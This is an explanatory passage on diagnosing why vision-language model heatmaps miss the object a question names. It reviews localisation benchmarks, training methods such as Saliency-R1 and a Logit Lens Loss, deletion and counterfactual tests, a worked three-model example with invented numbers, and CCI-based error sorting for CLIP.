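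Occlusion's IoU is higher on ImaGenome (22.2%) than on VinDR-CXR (13.6%), but marking the whole image would score far higher than occlusion on ImaGenome and well below it on VinDR-CXR. Even on ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion marked was correct, compared with 39% for the whole image. Its IoU there was low because it marked too little of large findings.

The fixed threshold could have disadvantaged some methods, so the researchers also tuned it for three of them on separate questions. Averaged over all cases, IoU rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. Gradient-weighted attention averages 26.3%. Tuning thus brought all three methods to about the score of a map that marks nearly everything, mostly by making them mark more.

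MedFocus, the researchers' own method, hides whole anatomical regions instead of squares. It outlines 11 regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by fitting a labelled normal X-ray to the patient's. It then blacks out the box around each region, or around a pair such as both lungs, and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t\max\big(0,\;\log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid x\text{ without }c)\big)$$

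Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $c$ is the hidden region. If hiding $c$ lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta_c$ is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. MedFocus returns the region with the largest drop as the explanation. If hiding a region never lowers the probability by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image.

Hiding a larger region usually removes more evidence, so this rule could favour large regions. But a control on some of the cases showed that location mattered too. Hiding the chosen region left the original answer with an average probability of 0.22, while hiding a region of the same size elsewhere left it at 0.57.

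MedFocus beats the whole-image level by 15 points on ImaGenome and 7 on VinDR-CXR. It takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, which may raise its score on that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, only 16% of the area it marked was correct, compared with 22% for occlusion, because a whole lung is much larger than most findings in it. Like the filter, MedFocus works by removing regions, so the benchmark also favours it over attention maps.

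### Training a model to score well

One way to fix maps that miss their objects is to train the model with boxes that people have drawn around the relevant region, as two methods from 2026 do.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses mass accuracy as a training reward. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response earns points for a correct answer, the right format and the share of its saliency map inside the box. Training then makes responses with above-average totals more likely. The map sums each image token's direct contribution, through the written reasoning, to the scores of the answer's words.

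On test questions, training with the map reward raised the share of the map inside the box from 19.3% to 30.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and hits in the pointing game from 24.5% to 38.6%. The same kind of training without the map reward reached 25.3% and 32.6%, so the reward accounts for a little less than half of each gain. The results don't include the average box size, so it is hard to say how far 30% is above chance.

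The map reward also improved the model's answers, by an average of 1.5 points across nine benchmarks. Surprisingly, a version that received only the map reward, with no points for correct answers, scored just 0.6 points below the complete method. This suggests that the reward does more than improve the map, although the differences are small.

The map depends on the words the model writes, so mentioning the boxed object more often might also raise the score without changing how the model arrives at the answer. Gong and colleagues' main deletion test supports the mapping method, but they ran it on a smaller model before this training, so it can't show whether the maps remained faithful afterwards.

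Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, train the image tokens directly. Their maps show the probability that the logit lens gives a word at each image token. For a word $v$ and a box that contains the tokens $P'$ out of all image tokens $P$, their Logit Lens Loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s\in P'}-\log p(v\mid s)+\frac{1}{|P\setminus P'|}\sum_{s\in P\setminus P'}-\log\big(1-p(v\mid s)\big)$$

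The first part of the loss raises the probability of "key" on the key's tokens, and the second lowers it everywhere else. Each part is an average over its own tokens, so the key's 4 patches count as much as the other 192. A mug's 49 patches would get the same total weight, which makes this loss fairer to small objects than a plain sum over patches.

The scores for the finished maps are less fair. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report cumulative IoU, which divides the total intersection over all images by the total union. If a map marks the mug perfectly in one image and marks nothing for the key in another, the cumulative IoU is 49/53, or 92%, while the average of the two IoUs is 50%.

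The table shows the results on RefCOCOg, a set of photographs with descriptions of objects. "Ordinary" training used the same data without the new loss. In the last two rows, the model writes out the boxes as coordinates, and a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 50%.

| Result | Before | Ordinary training | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlap, LLaVA-1.5 | 49.5% | 51.1% | 60.2% |
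| Map overlap, Qwen2.5-VL | 53.2% | 54.5% | 65.9% |
| Correct boxes, LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| Correct boxes, Qwen2.5-VL | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.3% |

The maps improved by about 11 to 13 points and the models' own boxes by about 1, although LLaVA-1.5's boxes, unlike Qwen2.5-VL's, had plenty of room to improve. Accuracy on two general question-answering benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The gain was larger in a pointing task on new kinds of objects, where LLaVA-1.5's typical error fell from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels. Some of what the models learned therefore carried over to their behaviour.

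The architecture helps to explain why the maps improved so much more than the boxes. The loss applies to the image tokens in the last layer, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki note that the model does not use these final vectors directly to predict the next word. Training could therefore improve the map greatly with little effect on the answer. It also adjusts earlier layers, which do affect the answer, and the gain in pointing probably comes from those adjustments.

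After either kind of training, a high overlap score on new images still shows that the model has learned to link a word or an answer to roughly the right place. It is much weaker evidence that the model relied on that place, because training raised the score directly. Akter and colleagues found with brain scans that overlap can improve without a consistent gain in faithfulness. A deletion test before and after training would show whether the answers had come to depend more on the region inside the box.

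## Diagnosing a heatmap that misses the named object

When someone asks about the key and the heatmap highlights the mug, the cause may be a brightness effect in the heatmap formula, a coarse grid, or a model that really uses the mug. One map isn't enough to tell these apart, but they respond differently to changes in the question or the picture, so a few more runs usually narrow them down.

Some checks come before any of those runs. If people can't agree on an outline for what the question asks about, as with "Is the desk tidy?", the referent is ill-defined and the map hasn't missed anything. It also helps to look at the raw scores, without smoothing or rescaling, and to compare each object's share of the map with its share of the image. A mug that covers 25% of the image and holds 28% of the map is only slightly over-represented. Anyone with access to the weights can also run a weight-randomisation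 test.

From then on, the tester should record the map and the answer's probability (or the match score, for a CLIP-type model) at every step. If an edit changes the map but not the answer, the heat probably came from the mapping method. If the answer changes too, the model probably used whatever the edit changed.

### Keep the picture and change the question

The quickest test is to ask several questions about the same photograph, such as "What colour is the key?", "What colour is the mug?" and "What colour is the lamp?" If the mug is equally hot for all three, the word "key" didn't cause the heat. The likely causes are then an attention sink, pixel brightness, or the part of a patch's score that is the same for every prompt. If the mug is hot for "key" and "mug" but not for "lamp", a fixed pattern is a poor explanation, and the model may be confusing the two objects or associating them.

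The key's share of the map also matters. Suppose it is 6% when the question is about the key and 2% otherwise. The mug still dominates both maps, but the threefold rise shows that the map depends on the text.

The questions should all have the same form. *Tinted Frames* found that changing a question's form altered attention about three times as much as changing the accompanying instructions. Switching from "What colour is the mug?" to "Is there a key?" changes the form as well as the object. Each question should also name only one object. *LookWise* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when and where a VLM should zoom in, describes how attention can spread over both objects when a question asks whether a bicycle is to the left or right of a motorcycle.

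A common shortcut is to divide the heatmap by one made with a general request to describe the image, as Zhang and colleagues did. Division exaggerates changes in patches with almost no attention. A wall patch whose attention goes from 0.0001 to 0.0004 scores 4, while a key patch that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 scores only 3. Viewing the two original maps side by side is safer.

### Keep the question and take away the picture

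The next test is whether the model needs the picture to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question with four kinds of image: the right one, a black one, a different image of the same kind, and an unrelated one. Before any extra training, the ten models they tested answered as if they had the evidence in 45% to 88% of the cases with a black or wrong image.

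If the model outputs "grey" with equal confidence for a black image, it may not have used the key's pixels in the photograph either, and a heatmap can explain little about its answer. The simplest fix is to repaint the key an unlikely colour, such as green, and use that picture for all later tests.

A photograph of another desk without a key is a stricter test than a black image, because it keeps everything that might suggest a key. Ahmed and colleagues trained the models to decline when the image didn't support the question, and most of the remaining failures involved images of this kind. These cases are also harder to judge, as two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for black images.

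When a model is tested without the picture, the prompt should not mention that the picture is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models scored highly on benchmarks without the images, but did markedly worse when told to guess without them.

In the map for the black image, hot patches that appear in the same places as before can't come from the mug, so they suggest sinks or a position effect. This check doesn't work for integrated gradients with a black baseline, because the formula then gives every pixel a score of zero.

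### Change one object and keep the right answer

Repainting the mug shouldn't change the answer to a question about the key. If the heatmap stops highlighting the mug once it is black and the answer stays the same, the mug's colour was affecting the heatmap but not the answer. The colour could have affected the heatmap through its formula or through the encoder's features. Changing the baseline helps to distinguish the two, because it changes the pixel factor in the formula but not the model's response to the photograph. If the answer changes with the mug's colour, the model relies on the mug.

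The tester should change size and position in separate edits. Doubling the key's width and height takes it from 4 patches to 16, so its attribution mass would rise fourfold even if its score per patch stayed the same. For this reason, the tester should compare scores per patch. Moving the mug to the edge of the desk shows whether the heat follows the object or stays in the middle of the picture.

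One further edit should change the correct answer, for example by repainting the key from green to purple. If the model's answer changes to purple, the model uses the key's pixels, even if the heatmap highlights another part of the image.

Image editors can alter more than the intended object. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an editor removed one object from each of 500 pictures, then processed the same pictures with the instruction to change nothing (an empty edit). Removal changed 9.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, and the empty edit changed 3.6%. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. One changed answer after one removal is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on the object, and the tester should always run the empty edit too.

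The same study rejected an edit if it changed more than a fifth of the pixels or if less than half of the changed area lay on the intended object. Only 36% to 41% of the candidates passed its filters, and a manual check of 141 examples still found errors in 12%. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) similarly requires enough change inside the object's outline and very little outside it. Another safeguard is to repeat the edit with a different editor. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* repeated all its object removals with an older type of editor, and the gap between models and people remained.

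### Hide the marked region, then the named object

The tester now runs the deletion test twice, once on the mug and once on the key, with control regions of the same size each time. The net effect of hiding a region $R$ is

$$\text{net}(R)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(\text{answer}\mid C_i\text{ hidden})-p(\text{answer}\mid R\text{ hidden})$$

where $C_1,\dots,C_n$ are the controls. If only the key has a clear net effect, the map is wrong about the mug. If only the mug does, the map is faithful and the fault is in the model. If both do, the model may be comparing the objects or using one as context for the other. If neither does, it may have guessed, or found the same evidence elsewhere in the picture. MedGround-Bench's filter requires a similar pair of results before it scores a map.

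With CLIP-type models, hiding the mug may also raise the match score for "key". In the toy embedding (49, 4), removing the mug raises the cosine with "key" from 0.08 to 1. *MSTAR* (2025), a system for finding text in photographs, reports an apparent real case. The image-text model BLIP matched a picture to its conspicuous words, "dead lakes park", but recognised the less conspicuous "old florida" only when those words were covered.

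Masking tests need a control because hiding any part of an image lowers accuracy somewhat. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a VLM with a built-in module for finding relevant regions. Masking the regions that this module ranked highest lowered accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it to 77.7%.

A single random control isn't enough, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show for attention heads in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They steered sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B towards either the correct or an incorrect cell of a picture grid, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer differed between the two. Random sets from the same layers gave differences from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 sets chosen by attention, including those chosen with the gaze-head method, did significantly better than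 its random controls. The original gaze-head experiment used only one random set for comparison, so its evidence that those heads are special is weaker than it looked.

Masking gave clearer results. Kadir and Sonntag stopped sets of heads from attending to the image. Masking two of the sets chosen by attention from the question's words lowered the right answer's probability more than masking any of the 250 random sets did.

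The same ranking works for regions of a picture. If $b$ of the $n$ controls lower the answer's probability at least as much as the region of interest does, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

The lowest possible value with 20 controls is 1/21, or 0.048. The key is easy to match, but the mug is 7 patches wide in a grid of 14. If the mug is in the middle of the picture, no square of the same size fits beside it. The controls then need other shapes with the same area, such as an L along two edges, and they mustn't cover the key.

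The hidden object must also be unrecognisable, so a person should check that the question can no longer be answered from the image. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the region that each question was about and compared six VLMs' next-word probabilities before and after. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions. In such cases for Qwen3-VL, a simple classifier could still tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time from the encoders' output, but the models' top word changed in only 2% to 11%. Zhang concludes that the language models failed to use information that was present in the encoders' output. But the encoders' output can change even if the object is still recognisable. A blurred key may still look like a key, in which case "yes" remains the right answer to "Is there a key?"

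### Run the model on an enlarged crop

If the key is too small for the patch grid, enlarging it should help. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, BLIP-2, an early VLM, answered "white" when asked for a bird's type, then gave increasing probability to "egret" as they cropped closer. In their test on text in photographs, adding an enlarged crop of the relevant text raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66% to 76% for the smallest text, but only from 69% to 72% for the largest.

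A tight crop around the key also removes the mug, so a better heatmap doesn't prove that resolution was the problem. The tester needs a second enlargement that keeps both objects in view. If the heat moves to the key in both versions, the grid was probably too coarse. If it moves only when the mug is gone, the mug was interfering.

Crop size needs some tuning. *InCue* found that ViCrop, Zhang and colleagues' automatic cropping method, gained only 1.0% with its official settings but became competitive when the crop size and attention layer were tuned for each benchmark. A crop can also make the answer worse. In an example from *LookWise*, a model was asked what action was prohibited. The correct answer was "speeding", but after a crop around a sign reading "SLOW DOWN", the model answered "slow down".

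### From results to causes

| Likely cause | Results that point to it | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined referent | People outline different regions, or none | People agree on the outline |
| Pixel arithmetic | Heat on the mug changes with its colour and with the baseline, but the answer doesn't | The formula contains no pixel values |
| Attention sink | A few isolated patches stay hot for every question, and hiding them changes nothing | The heat has the mug's shape and moves with it |
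| Embedding dominance | Hiding or shrinking the mug raises the match score for "key" | Hiding the mug lowers the score |
| Patch resolution | Heat moves to the key when both objects are enlarged | Enlarging the key changes nothing |
| Real reliance by the model | Hiding or repainting the mug changes the answer more than the controls do | Only changes to the key affect the answer |

In similarity maps, the part of the score that all prompts share stays the same for every question, as a sink does, but it can have the mug's shape. Subtracting the average map over many prompts shows how much of the heat comes from this shared part.

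### Three models and one desk

Suppose three teams test three generative VLMs on the desk photograph, and every heatmap puts 55% of its mass on the red mug. The teams have already repainted the key green to prevent guessing. The numbers are invented, and each probability is for the answer that model gave to the original picture.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of map | Integrated gradients, black baseline | Gradient-weighted attention | Gradient-weighted attention |
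| Answer and probability | green, 0.80 | red, 0.60 | green, 0.80 |
| Mug's share when asked about the lamp | 53% | 30% | 41% |
| Probability with a black picture | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answer after the mug is painted black | green | black | green |
| Mug's share after the mug is painted black | 6% | 54% | 50% |
| Probability with the key hidden | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Average for key-sized controls | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
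| Probability with the mug hidden | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Average and range for mug-sized controls | 0.74 (0.66–0.79) | 0.54 (0.45–0.60) | 0.63 (0.45–0.75) |
| Answer with a crop of the key added | green, 0.90 | green, 0.70 | green, 0.95 |

Model A uses the key. Hiding the key has a net effect of 0.67, while hiding the mug has no more effect than hiding anything else of the same size. The heat on the mug almost disappears when the mug is turned black, so the likely cause is how the mapping method uses pixel values. The team should change that method, not the model.

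Model B reports the mug's colour instead of the key's. Its answer changes from red to black when the mug does, so the heatmap is right to highlight the mug. With the crop, the model answers "green", which suggests that it relies on the mug because the key is too small for it to recognise in the full image. The error therefore comes from both real reliance on the mug and limited patch resolution, and a better heatmap wouldn't correct it.

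The cause is unclear for Model C. The model uses the key to some extent, since hiding the key has a net effect of 0.28. Hiding the mug has a net effect of 0.08, well within the range of the controls, so the model may or may not use the mug as well. Cropping helps a lot, but it also removes the mug, so the results fit a coarse grid, a weak reliance on the mug, or both. The most useful next test would be to enlarge the picture with the mug still in it.

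### Planting a target in a known place

Testing one photograph can't show whether a mapping method always fails in certain parts of the image. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, test for such failures in similarity maps from models such as ColPali, which searches scanned documents by comparing query words with patches of a page. They place a known target, exactly one patch in size, in each position of the patch grid in turn. The targets range from a plain marked patch to a word surrounded by other text.

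At each position, Zimmermann and Boussard record whether the hottest patch is the target, how many patches are hotter than the target, how similar the target is to the query, and how far the target is from the hottest patch. They express this distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, so 0 is a hit and 1 means the two patches are in opposite corners.

The results varied with position in the grid, with an O-shaped pattern for ColPali and a gradient towards the bottom left for ColQwen. Words with related meanings elsewhere in the image made localisation worse for ColPali and ColQwen but slightly better for Gemma. Localisation generally improved as the images became more realistic, so failures on the simplest images may overstate the problem.

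Someone testing the desk photograph can do the same by pasting the key into a few dozen positions and asking the same question each time. If the map misses the key only in certain places, position is probably the cause. Pasting in the key provides ground truth only for localisation, so checking whether the model used the key still requires a deletion test.

### Sorting errors with CCI

For a large set of pictures, running every test by hand is impractical. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, automate part of the diagnosis for CLIP-type models. Their mapping method is CCI, which masks one group of similar patches at a time. If blocking attention to group $k$ lowers the match score from $s$ to $s_k$, every patch in that group gets the weight

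$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

CCI did better than Grad-ECLIP in a deletion test on ImageNet photographs, with an area under the curve of 0.181 compared with 0.246 (lower is better).

Agarwal and colleagues sort CLIP's mistakes by making a CCI map for the label that CLIP wrongly chose. A segmentation tool outlines the foreground, and they classify the mistake as foreground-driven or background-driven depending on which region the map overlaps more.

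They first applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into easy and hard sets to study unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32% of the easy set and 47% of the hard set, but the share of mistakes driven by the background was nearly the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. CLIP made many more mistakes by confusing similar-looking animals, so its lower accuracy on the hard set doesn't show that it relied on the background.

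Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which changes one thing at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 classes and gave each image 20 new backgrounds, producing 33,000 pictures. Each picture also has 11 altered versions, with changes such as a smaller object, a new viewpoint or a flip, bringing the total to 396,000.

*Concept Regions Matter* tested 18 CLIP variants. In all of them, shrinking the object and changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy the most, but only shrinking also led to a large rise in background-driven mistakes. With smaller objects, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 52% to 25%, and the background-driven share of its mistakes rose from 16% to 34%. Background-driven mistakes therefore rose from about 7% to 25% of all pictures. In one example from the paper's supplement, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car once the elephant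 was made smaller.

Part of this rise may come from the scoring, because a smaller object leaves more background for a map to overlap with by chance. In *PCLM*'s test, CCI was also close to chance at locating small targets in two of the three collections of ordinary scenes. The elephant example suggests that some of the effect is real, but the exact increase is doubtful.

The sorting also can't single out mistakes where CLIP relies on a distractor, which matter most in the desk example. The segmentation prompt asks for the named class and "foreground objects", so the foreground includes distractors. If CLIP relied on the mug instead of the key, the mistake would count as foreground-driven. Outlining the mug and the key separately would fix this. The segmentation tool seems accurate enough, since its outlines had an average IoU of 0.93 with existing annotations on 12,419 images.

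The main paper and the supplement differ on whether CCI blocks attention in every layer or only in the last one. If it blocks only the last, information from the mug's patches may already have spread to other patches, in which case CCI would underestimate the mug's importance.

### A tidy map and a wrong answer

Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation between a heatmap's tidiness and a correct answer, even though a map with one compact hot area looks more trustworthy than a scattered one. They measured tidiness by the entropy of the attention map, which is low when the attention is concentrated, and by the number of separate areas left after keeping only the strongest attention. The result was the same for both measures. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same data, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

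In one example, PaliGemma, a small VLM, had to say whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single compact area, but it wrongly answered "no".

Masking the patches with the most attention lowered accuracy, so attention still mattered to the answers. The maps also contained some information about correctness, but not in a form people can see. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 73% of the time. A classifier trained on the hidden state of a single layer did so 96% of the time for LLaVA.

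Neither tidiness measure depends on where the hot area is, so a correlation near zero isn't surprising. The result gives no reason to trust a neat map, but it doesn't show that heat on the right object is worthless. The models are also fairly old and small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

Agreement across repeated answers was a better guide to whether the model was right. Mann and colleagues asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. When all ten answers agreed, the answer was right 91% of the time.

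### Several causes at once and closed models

The table of causes works best when one cause dominates, because removing one of several may expose another. For example, after Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed the sinks from Qwen3-VL-8B, the hottest patch still missed the target in more than half of the images.

Testing changes in combination can show whether two causes act independently. For model C, the team could test all four combinations of mug present or absent and picture enlarged or not. Suppose the probability of "green" is 0.80 at first, 0.88 with the mug edited out, 0.90 with the picture enlarged and 0.98 with both changes. The separate gains of 0.08 and 0.10 add up to the combined gain of 0.18, so the mug and the coarse grid lower the probability independently. If enlarging the picture had helped only when the mug was gone, the two causes would depend on each other, and a single-cause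 diagnosis would be misleading.

Attention maps, gradients and hidden states are unavailable for closed models, but most of the tests above need only the model's answers. Tokas, Nair and Jackson (2026) use this approach for black-box models in *Hide and Seek*. Their method finds images that contain a concept, locates the concept in each one, masks it and measures the change in the output. They applied it to tasks including image captioning and satellite image segmentation.

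If a service doesn't report probabilities either, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the estimate is imprecise. With 30 repeats and a true rate of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.07, so the tester would detect model B's reliance on the mug but could easily miss a difference of 0.08 like the one in model C.
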